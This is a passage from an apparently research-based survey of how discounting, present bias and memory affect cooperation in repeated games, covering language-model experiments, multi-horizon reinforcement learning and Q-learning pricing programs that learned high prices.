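If the bias lasts longer than one round, the harshest punishment may have to cycle indefinitely, with profits repeatedly jumping and then gradually declining. Obara and Park compare this to Edgeworth cycles, in which firms repeatedly undercut each other until prices jump back up. None of this affects the thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma, where permanent mutual defection is both the harshest punishment and an equilibrium of the single round.

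A discount factor that depends on how the game is played, as in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* (Kochov and Song, 2020), does not by itself cause preference reversals. With some such discount factors, the efficient outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is for the players to take turns defecting.

### Where could an AI agent's present bias come from?

Standard reinforcement learning uses a single γ, which discounts exponentially, so a present bias would have to come from something else, such as uncertainty about when the game will end. Suppose an agent thinks the continuation probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.99. It expects to reach the next round with probability 0.745. Each round it reaches makes 0.99 more likely, so its estimated chance of reaching another rises to 0.83 after one round, 0.89 after two, and 0.99 after ten.

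The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the risk of a game ending can produce an exactly hyperbolic discount curve. If the risk is a known constant λ, the chance that the game lasts until time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. If λ is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance is 1/(1+kt). *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that this explanation leaves no role for a dislike of waiting. In a repeated game, the curve would come entirely from p, the probability that the game continues.

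An agent that remembers how long the game has lasted would update its estimate and keep to its plans. If the agent instead starts every round afresh, it would keep giving the next round a weight of 0.745, although it had planned to give that round more, so it would act as if it were present-biased. This is conjecture for current AI systems, and the language models in the job-search tests barely reacted even to a stated chance of ending.

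Engineers can make an agent discount the near future more steeply than the far future by averaging over several discount factors. If an agent estimates the value of each action with γ = 0.5 and with γ = 0.99 and acts on the average, a reward's weight falls to 0.745 after one step and 0.615 after two. Averaging γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 gives a weight of exactly 1/(1+t) after t steps.

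Fedus and colleagues built agents that approximate this average with a limited set of discounts. They first tested the method on a single choice between paths. Longer paths led to larger rewards, but each step carried an unknown risk of death. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents that used a single γ.

The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong form of Q-learning, in 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned with several discount factors and acted on only one did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from learning over several horizons rather than from acting hyperbolically. Engineers can build hyperbolic discounting into an agent, but there is little reason to do so based on the Atari results.

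*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that learn how much weight to give each discount in each situation. In small grid worlds, the weights usually moved towards the horizons that suited the task, but in about half the runs on the hardest task they settled on poor horizons. Training adjusted the weights to predict the undiscounted total reward, so the resulting mixture of discounts need not be hyperbolic.

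Language models might also acquire a present bias by imitating human text. The evidence is indirect. GPT-4o made hyperbolic choices about money, for instance, but this doesn't show that imitation caused them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it an open question whether the hyperbolic form fits language models. The discount rates they measured with the Kirby questionnaire can't answer it, because the questionnaire's scoring assumes hyperbolic discounting. Human writing also contains plenty of advice to be patient, so it is unclear which tendency a model would copy.

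Finally, an agent may look present-biased because it calculates badly. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked people to value sums such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4% and the experimenters paid the result immediately. The correct answer is about $30.60, whatever a person's time preference. People still undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. This hyperbolic pattern was 86% as strong as in choices with real delays, and fitting the usual model gave a β of 0.85.

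An agent can seem to discount the near future more steeply than the far future when its answers respond too weakly to the length of the delay. Suppose its true discount factor is 0.96 a month, but each weight it calculates is shifted a fifth of the way towards 0.5. It would then seem to have a monthly discount factor of 0.87 for a delay of one month and almost 0.98 for a delay of seven years.

The same people's answers to the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.34. Enke and colleagues also separated the choices that people made confidently and consistently from the rest and compared the two groups. They estimate that errors explain at least 90% of the fall in impatience over longer delays. All their participants were human, so applying this to AI is conjecture. It is plausible for small language models, whose answers about money were often erratic, but less so for models that calculate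 reliably.

Researchers could put the same "shrinking" questions to a language model. If its answers also showed the hyperbolic pattern, calculation errors would be the likely cause. Enke and colleagues also recommend delaying both payments by the same amount and checking whether the choice changes, a test of present bias that these errors do not distort. The equivalent in a repeated game would be to ask an agent one round ahead what move it will make, and then check whether it makes that move.

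## What must an agent remember to reward or punish past conduct?

An agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner that doesn't remember the agent's past conduct, however patient the agent is. If the partner cooperates with a fixed probability q in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent earns 3q points a round on average by cooperating and 1 + 4q by defecting. Defecting therefore gains it 1 + q points each round and doesn't reduce its later payoffs, whatever the discount factor δ.

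### Two machines with one bit each

Game theorists often draw a strategy as a machine with a few internal states. Each state has a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both need two states, here called "trusting" and "punishing", and both start in the trusting state.

| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
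|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Trusting | Cooperate | Trusting | Punishing |
| Tit-for-tat | Punishing | Defect | Trusting | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Trusting | Cooperate | Trusting | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Punishing | Defect | Punishing | Punishing |

The two machines differ in a single entry, and each needs one bit to store its current state. A strategy that punishes for three rounds and then forgives has four states, so it needs two bits. An agent that plays tit-for-tat with 100 partners needs 100 bits and a reliable way to tell the partners apart.

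Many AI agents carry no such state and instead see a transcript of recent rounds. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) points out that a machine with finitely many states can react to events arbitrarily far in the past, while an agent that sees only a fixed window of recent rounds cannot. A grim-trigger player that sees only its partner's last ten moves will forget a defection after ten cooperative ones. If it also sees its own moves, it needs only the last round. It cooperates only if both players cooperated in that round, so its own defections keep the punishment going.

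Even a short window can deter defection. Suppose an agent defects whenever its partner defected in either of the last two rounds. To restore cooperation after defecting, the partner has to cooperate for two rounds and earn nothing in either. Steady cooperation then requires δ ≥ 0.5, the same threshold as against grim trigger.

### What short memories can sustain

In the standard folk theorem, players can react to the entire history of the game. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, show that two patient players can sustain mutual cooperation while remembering only a fixed number of rounds. If one player departs from mutual cooperation or mutual punishment, the two moves in that round differ, so both players can recognise the offence without older records.

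Taking turns is harder to sustain. Suppose two players alternate, with one defecting while the other cooperates, so that each averages 2.5 points a round. Any departure is supposed to trigger permanent defection, but the players remember only the last M rounds. If only the oldest remembered round shows a departure, the player whose turn it is to cooperate can do so instead of defecting as the punishment requires. That player loses 1 point, but the departure is then forgotten and the alternation resumes. A patient player will accept that loss, so the threat of permanent punishment isn't credible, even with a larger M.

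Mailath and Olszewski's remedy is to set aside certain rounds, at dates fixed in advance, in which players signal whether to continue the pattern or punish. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian's *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (2011) needs no fixed dates. Its players regularly perform distinctive sequences of moves, so that the recent record always shows what should come next. This lets sufficiently patient players come close to any payoffs above the minimum that others can force on them.

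*Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) found that remembering only the previous round can be enough when players have many possible moves. Players can encode the whole history in tiny variations of their latest move. Two firms could in principle do this with the last digits of their prices.

These results assume that players see each other's moves accurately. Barlo and colleagues cite work by Cole and Kocherlakota on a prisoner's dilemma in which players see only noisy signals of each other's moves. In some versions of that game, if both players must always make the same move as each other, constant defection is the only equilibrium with finite memory, whatever the discount factor. Other equilibria exist if memory is unlimited.

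### Where a deployed agent can keep a record

A language-model agent's memory of earlier sessions depends on the software around the model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the "harness". The record of those sessions can be stored in any of several places.

| Place | How long the record can last | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Context window (the text the model can currently see) | Until the session ends | The harness trims early rounds |
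| Notes the agent saves | Across sessions | The agent never writes the defection down |
| Memory store | Across sessions and sometimes across agents | A search misses the entry |
| Operator's logs | As long as the operator keeps them | The agent has no access |
| Shared reputation system | Across partners | A cheat returns under a new name |

By late 2026 the main assistants could keep information across sessions. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024 and began drawing on past chats a year later. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a stronger system that combines information from many conversations in the background and revises it over time. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the system doesn't keep every detail or search the user's history for every response. Temporary chats don't create memories.

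Anthropic gives developers more direct control over memory. Its *Memory tool* lets Claude models create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, in a directory that the developer's application manages. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic announced a public beta of a ready-made version for agents that run on its platform. Developers can give each customer a separate memory store or attach one read-only store to many sessions, according to the website i-SCOOP.

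The tools needed for tit-for-tat are therefore widely available. But OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory around a user's preferences and projects, so a firm that wants a record of how its suppliers behave would be wise to ask for one.

### A partner that restarts every week

Suppose a hotel and a restaurant each use a purchasing agent, and the two agents place a joint order for fish every Monday. Cooperating means paying a fair share of the bill, and defecting means underpaying. The hotel's agent has instructions to pay its full share unless the restaurant has underpaid before, but it restarts each Monday without memory. It never finds evidence of underpayment, so it always pays its full share.

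The restaurant's agent can underpay every week and collect 5 points each time, while the hotel gets nothing. The table shows what the restaurant can earn if its effective discount factor is 0.9.

| What the hotel's agent sees | Restaurant always pays in full | Restaurant's best plan that starts with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 50 |
| A note of whether the restaurant paid last week (tit-for-tat) | 30 | 29.3 |
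| A permanent mark if it has ever cheated (grim trigger) | 30 | 14 |

A note as short as "restaurant underpaid last week" is enough to make honesty slightly better than cheating for the restaurant's agent, and the permanent mark makes it much better. In both cases the agent must know that the record exists, because a secret record can be used to punish cheating but won't deter it.

The restaurant's agent doesn't need a good memory to exploit a partner that keeps no record, because it simply underpays every Monday. This fits Press and Dyson's result that remembering more than an opponent gives a player no strategic edge, as summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025). The forgetful partner can be exploited because it can't retaliate. If it realised this, its best response would be to underpay too, and each side would then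 get 1 point a week instead of 3.

A public record would also restore the deterrent. If the fish market published every firm's payment history, the hotel's agent could check it each Monday without storing anything, and the restaurant would also risk its dealings with other firms by not paying. The record need not go back far. An agent that restarts every week is much like a series of short-lived partners, and *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that, in a class of games, a sufficiently patient player can profit from a good reputation among such partners even if they see only its latest move.

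Language models can form reputations of this kind. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents that kept their memories over 50 games of Avalon, a hidden-role game, came to describe one another in stable terms. But *CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation records produced much less cooperation among language models than repeated play with the same partner did.

### Experiments that vary memory

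The clearest experiment is in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They had copies of the same model play four games against each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Every prompt told the model to maximise its long-run reward and gave a high probability, such as 99%, that the game would continue. The stated reasons for patience were therefore the same however many past rounds the models could see.

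With no history, the seven models cooperated in 3% to 82% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. With one round of history, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time. Longer histories often reduced cooperation.

| Game and model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
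| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, probably because a long transcript still shows old defections and the retaliation they provoked. The agents then behave more like grim-trigger players, who cope badly with mistakes. If each of two such players defects by accident in 1% of rounds, their cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average.

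Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the prompt caused the drop in cooperation by keeping 80 rounds visible but replacing the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the record mattered more than its length. They also trained the small model Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-run benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game, and also rose in the three games it hadn't been trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. All seven models in the study are also much less capable than the best current ones.

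The format of the record seems to matter much less. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) audited a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same model, presenting the same history as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. For GPT-5.2, the largest difference in cooperation was 6.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a difference of 13.8 points, but it was not statistically significant. By contrast, rewriting GPT-5.2's description of its own role from prose into a bulleted list cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%.

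This is what we would expect if agents mainly need to know whether their partner defected, since all four formats include that fact. But the test was easy for GPT-5.2. According to a companion paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the memory tests used only the prose description, with which GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated, so its histories contained few defections that a format could obscure.

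### How the record can fail

A summary can leave out when the restaurant cheated. "The restaurant paid in full in 19 of 20 weeks" is true whether it cheated last week or five months ago, so an agent that reads only this sentence can't play tit-for-tat. Retrieval can also fail. If the hotel's agent retrieves a note of last week's cheating with probability r, and assumes the restaurant paid in full when it finds no note, tit-for-tat deters cheating only when rδ ≥ 2/3. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that ChatGPT scored 82.8% on OpenAI's test of factual recall in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier. If the agent retrieved notes about cheating at that 82.8% rate, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.67 to 0.81.

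An agent may also punish the wrong party. Barlo and colleagues (2011) construct a game in which any of three players can produce the same pattern of moves by resisting punishment. Once this pattern fills the players' memory, they can't tell who the original offender was, so at least one player can profit by disrupting its own punishment until the others forget. A simpler version of this problem arises if a cheating firm returns with a new agent under a different account name, or if an agent records one supplier's offence under another's name.

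Anyone who can edit an agent's record of past conduct can also prevent punishment. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, invented histories made agents trust partners that had defected. Operators can also delete records. On Anthropic's platform, permanently deleting a memory store removes all its contents and their earlier versions, according to i-SCOOP. Even routine deletion can undermine cooperation if it happens on a known date. Suppose both purchasing agents know that all records of their dealings disappear every 13 weeks. Week 13 is then effectively a known last round, so cooperation unravels back to week 1, as it did in the game with exactly 100 rounds.

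## Do language models cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue?

Researchers can test the grim-trigger prediction on language models by stating in the prompt how likely another round is, then raising that probability past the critical discount factor while keeping everything else the same. A model that takes future rounds into account should rarely cooperate below that value, and may cooperate above it but need not.

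Prompts can state either a continuation probability or a discount factor. Most of the prompts described here give a continuation probability, p, and tell the model to maximise its total points, so the effective discount factor should equal p, as in the job-search tests.

### A human experiment rerun on six models

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated on language models an experiment that Pedro Dal Bó had run on people. A player received 100 for defecting against a cooperator, 65 for mutual cooperation, 35 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating against a defector. The critical discount factor against grim trigger is therefore 35/65, or about 0.54. Some prompts gave a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and others announced a fixed number of rounds.

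| Share of cooperative moves | One round announced | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3% | 9.2% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| All six models | 16.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
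| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

When the probability that the game would continue rose from 0.5 to 0.75, people's cooperation rate rose by about 10 percentage points, while the models' rate stayed at about 38%. No model cooperated noticeably more, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less.

A game that continues with probability 0 is a single round, so the first two columns describe the same game. People cooperated about equally in both, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even a zero chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future prompts models to cooperate regardless of the incentives. The two Claude models account for nearly all of this effect, while the other four averaged about 9% cooperation in both columns.

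Claude 3.5 already cooperated every time at p = 0, so a higher p could not raise its cooperation. o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two of the three models that reasoned at length before answering, almost always defected. Defecting is correct at p = 0 and p = 0.5, but at p = 0.75 it is correct only for a player who expects most partners to defect. If each partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, defecting is better when fewer than about 31% of partners play grim trigger. The two models' defection at p = 0.75 could therefore reflect a low estimate of how many partners would cooperate rather than a failure to account for p.

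The samples were also small. Every figure for a single round is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests 32 choices per model, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Two models that reacted in opposite ways

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The games used the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, the model received up to 20 earlier moves and the probability that the match would end after that round. After each of five phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

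The main comparison was between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In the table, "forgave" means that the model cooperated in the round after it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

| Chance of ending | p | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini forgave | GPT-4o mini forgave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
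| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% | 0% | 16.7% |

As the game's chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became harsher and GPT-4o mini became more forgiving. The difference was larger after a model had successfully cheated its partner. In those cases, Gemini's rate of returning to cooperation fell from 20.2% to 12.8%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 33.3% to 55.9%.

Both of those settings are above the thresholds of 0.5 for grim trigger and 0.67 for tit-for-tat, so the theory doesn't require cooperation to fall from one setting to the other. It does require a fall when the chance of ending is 75%, because the 25% chance of continuing is below both thresholds. Cooperating with a grim-trigger player is then worth 4 points, while defecting is worth about 5.3. In that setting, Gemini almost always defected and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than it had in the other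 settings and died out by the third phase.

The models also wrote a short explanation for each move. In a sample of these, Gemini mentioned the length of the game in 94% and GPT-4o mini in 76%. GPT-4o mini cooperated more often when it mentioned the length (91%) than when it did not (84%). In one explanation, it correctly stated the 75% chance of the game ending but gave it too little weight, cooperating to build trust in case the game continued.

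Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as some strategies spread. Gemini spent much of the 75% tournament playing against copies of itself. The fall in its cooperation from 77% to 2% is too large for these limitations to explain, since Gemini never cooperated even after a round of mutual cooperation. The smaller changes between the 10% and 25% tournaments are less certain.

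### Repetition helps, but the probability doesn't matter

*CoopEval*, published in April 2026, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the critical discount factor is 0.5 against both grim trigger and tit-for-tat. With these payoffs, the average score per round equals 1 plus the share of cooperative moves, so the published scores can be converted into cooperation rates.

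In single-round games, the six models cooperated about 10% of the time. The table shows the results for repeated games, played either with one partner or with a new partner each round.

| Stated p | Same partner | New partners, with their records | New partners, with their records and those of their past partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |

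Repetition with the same partner greatly raised cooperation, but cooperation showed no steady trend as *p*, the probability that the game continues, rose. According to *CoopEval*, Pal and colleagues had also found five language models insensitive to this probability. With new partners and only their own records, cooperation fell as the game became more likely to continue, the opposite of what the incentives favour.

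The experiment tested repeated games at p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all above the critical value. Cooperation is worthwhile at all three against a partner who retaliates, so a perfectly rational player could cooperate equally often at each. Moving from a single round to p = 0.7 does cross the critical value, but it also introduces a record of past moves and a prompt about repeated play. Any of these changes could have caused the increase in cooperation.

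The weaker result with new partners seems to reflect poor reasoning about reputation more than a lack of patience. The prompts showed the models each partner's record and told them that future partners would see their own. Yet the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. A player who expects to be treated this way has less reason to build a good reputation, however much they care about later rounds.

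### Models that follow a stated discount factor

The clearest response to a numerical chance of continuation comes from a different game. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had nine copies of a model play a donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. The two players then switch roles and find new partners, so the recipient can't return the favor directly, but it can post a public message about how the donor behaved.

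In the prompt, the game was endless and each agent's goal was to maximise its total reward, discounted by a stated δ. An agent that donates now can expect to receive 5 points in the next round if others reward its good reputation. Its payoffs are then −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on, which have a discounted total of (5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²). An agent that refuses to donate and receives nothing afterwards gets 0. Donating is therefore worth more than refusing when δ is above the critical discount factor of 0.2.

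| Donations made | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as reasoning models and the last four as chat models. As δ crossed the threshold, the average cooperation rate rose from 14% to 70% for the reasoning models and from 50% to 63% for the chat models. o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts.

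In its written reasoning at δ = 0.5, DeepSeek estimated that cooperating was worth about 2 points, which matches the formula. At δ = 0.1, it concluded that it would lose less from a damaged reputation than the 1 point it saved by refusing.

The stated δ did not produce cooperation by itself. When the researchers removed the public messages but kept δ at 0.99, all four reasoning models refused to donate every time, since future partners could no longer learn what they had done. The models also almost never donated when the messages were present but the last round was known. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes refused at δ = 0.99 even with the messages, and in one case its stated reason was that nobody could reward or punish it later. It had been given a high δ but failed to foresee how others would respond.

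The main prompts gave these models information about the game's equilibria. Removing it made little difference at δ = 0.99 for the strongest reasoning models, but the reported test did not cover δ = 0.1 or 0.5. So we don't know whether the models would switch as sharply without that information.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

The experiments are easier to compare if we look only at what happened on either side of the critical discount factor.

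| Experiment | Critical value | Values compared | Cooperation below and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, six models | 0.54 | p = 0.5 and 0.75 | 38% and 38% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gemini | 0.50 | p = 0.25 and 0.75 | 2% and 77% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | p = 0.25 and 0.75 | 96% and 87% |
| Zhu and colleagues, reasoning models | 0.20 | δ = 0.1 and 0.5 | 14% and 70% |
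| Zhu and colleagues, chat models | 0.20 | δ = 0.1 and 0.5 | 50% and 63% |

The results disagree partly because researchers chose different continuation probabilities. In Zheng and colleagues' test, 0.5 is only just below the critical value, so a model would need to calculate carefully to treat it differently from 0.75. The two experiments that found strong responses used probabilities well below the critical value.

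A baseline tendency to cooperate whatever the incentives explains much of the rest. GPT-4o mini almost always cooperated in the donation game at every δ, and in the tournaments it cooperated most when it had the least reason to. Older models often behaved this way. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were more inclined to cooperate than people and usually began by trusting the other player. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested models against 240 classic strategies and also found them nice and generous, though they retaliated.

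A model that is simply inclined to cooperate can appear patient. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper compared this with the prediction for a game whose length the players know. According to a later correction, the models were not told how long the game would last. They may have assumed it would continue for a long time, or cooperated without considering its length. They could also send each other messages, which may have increased cooperation.

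Models tend to cooperate less when they reason before answering. In the donation game at δ = 0.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 donated 27% of the time without reasoning and never when it reasoned first. In the memory experiments by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it answered without reasoning, however much history it could see. A model that immediately answers "cooperate" writes no reasoning that could take p into account. Reasoning gives a model the chance to consider p, but doesn't guarantee that p will affect its choice. In Zheng and colleagues' test, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected, while Claude 3.7, which also reasoned at length, cooperated more than 60% of the time even at p = 0.

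Newer models also behave differently in single-round games. In the *CoopEval* experiments, every model except GPT-4o, including two that did not use a separate reasoning mode, defected in nearly every such game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation still differs between companies and between generations of models. A general result about language models may therefore depend on which models the researchers included.

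Finally, the prompt's wording can change the task. A model may do a calculation if the prompt states a discount factor and mentions equilibria, but it may easily treat a chance of another round as a general hint that relationships matter. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves "blue" and "yellow" so that models are less likely to recognise the game. But its prompt also describes the model as a human with limited ability to find the best strategy, which could influence the model's choices as much as the familiar names would.

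### Following a discount factor is different from having one

When o4-mini donates at δ = 0.99 and refuses at δ = 0.1, it is following an instruction about what to maximise. The experiment shows that the model can use a discount factor correctly, but does not measure which one it would use if the prompt didn't supply any.

Varying the continuation probability p comes closer to measuring how heavily the model itself weights later points. Suppose a model is told that its partner plays grim trigger, and the critical discount factor is 0.5. If the model starts to cooperate once p reaches 0.6, its effective discount factor pδ is 0.5 at that point, so its own discount factor δ is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A model with δ = 1 would switch at p = 0.5.

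This calculation works only if the model has no other reason to cooperate or defect. No discount factor can explain why Claude 3.5 cooperated at p = 0, because there was no later round to value. For o1 and DeepSeek-R1, defection at p = 0.75 would imply a δ below about 0.72 if they had been certain that their opponents played grim trigger. They had no such assurance, so they could just as well have defected out of distrust.

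A better experiment would tell the model exactly how its partner will respond and vary the continuation probability p in small steps on both sides of the threshold. It would include single-round games to measure how often the model cooperates when there are no future rounds. The prompt would also have to say whose points matter without telling the model to maximise their undiscounted total, because that instruction already sets the discount factor δ to 1. If the model then began cooperating only at a p well above the threshold, this would be the first good evidence that the model itself is impatient, which the questionnaires about money could not provide.

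An agent's ability to follow a stated discount factor may matter more to its operator than any built-in preference. The operator can ask for a patient negotiator, and a capable reasoning model will probably negotiate patiently if it also knows that others will remember its conduct. The operator can just as easily ask for an agent that ignores the future.

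## Do pricing algorithms collude because they are patient or because of how they learn?

A language model can follow a discount factor stated in its prompt, but a Q-learning program has one built into the formula that updates its estimates. Researchers can set this training discount, γ, to any value and see what the program learns. Economists have used such programs to study whether pricing software can learn to collude without being told to. Early experiments suggested that patient programs could learn to collude by punishing rivals that undercut them. In later experiments, programs that gave no weight to future profits also charged high prices.

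### Two programs and fifteen prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, the firms' programs each pick one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 at the same time. In a single round of competition, both firms would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

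Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, 3,375 estimates to learn. The programs start by choosing at random and experiment less over time. They have no information about demand and can't communicate. In the main version, γ is 0.95.

Learning ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier.

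Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The average was between 70% and 90% across all the learning rates and amounts of experimentation they tried. It was 85% in the version they examined most closely, 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Patient players could sustain such prices. With the demand formula in the experiment, a firm earns about 0.34 per period when both charge the monopoly price and 0.22 when both charge the competitive price. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price can earn at most 0.41 for one period. With these profits, the critical discount factor under grim trigger is about 0.4, far below 0.95.

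### The forced undercut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if one program undercut the other. After learning had finished, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that earned it the most in that period. They then let both programs follow their learned rules.

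The other program cut its price in the next period, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The undercut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% or 4%. Punishments were harsher under the settings that produced higher profits.

As the researchers lowered γ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit measure fell smoothly from over 80% to 16%. Even that 16% may be little evidence of collusion, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price, and rounding up to the next one would produce about 12% by itself. Programs with a high γ but no memory of past prices also earned little more than the competitive profit.

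This seemed to fit the standard theory of collusion. The programs were set to count later profits, the simulated market had no last period, and each program had its rival's previous price as an input. They arrived at high prices through trial and error rather than foresight. When later profits didn't count or the programs had no record of past prices, the high prices mostly disappeared.

Profits rose again slightly when γ fell below 0.35, although players should find collusion harder as they become less patient. Calvano and colleagues suspected that changing γ also changes how fast the programs learn.

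### High prices with no future to protect

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) studied two Q-learners with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) and no memory of past prices. Each set the price for one of two firms selling identical goods that cost 2 to make. Customers bought from the cheaper firm at any price up to 10, and the firms split the sales if they charged the same. Competition should have pushed the price to just above 2. In 100 runs, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

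This happened because each program learned only about the price it had just charged. Its estimates of what each price would earn all started between 10 and 20, which is more than any price could earn, so it tried one price after another and lowered each estimate when the price earned less.

Suppose both programs end up charging 8. Each then earns 3 per period, half of the total profit of 6. Charging 7.9 would win every customer and earn 5.9. But a program may have tried 7.9 only in periods when its rival charged less and it sold nothing. At the learning rate of 0.1 used in the experiment, 16 such periods would lower an estimate of 15 for that price to about 2.8. Since this is less than the 3 it earns by charging 8, the program never tries 7.9 again and never corrects the estimate.

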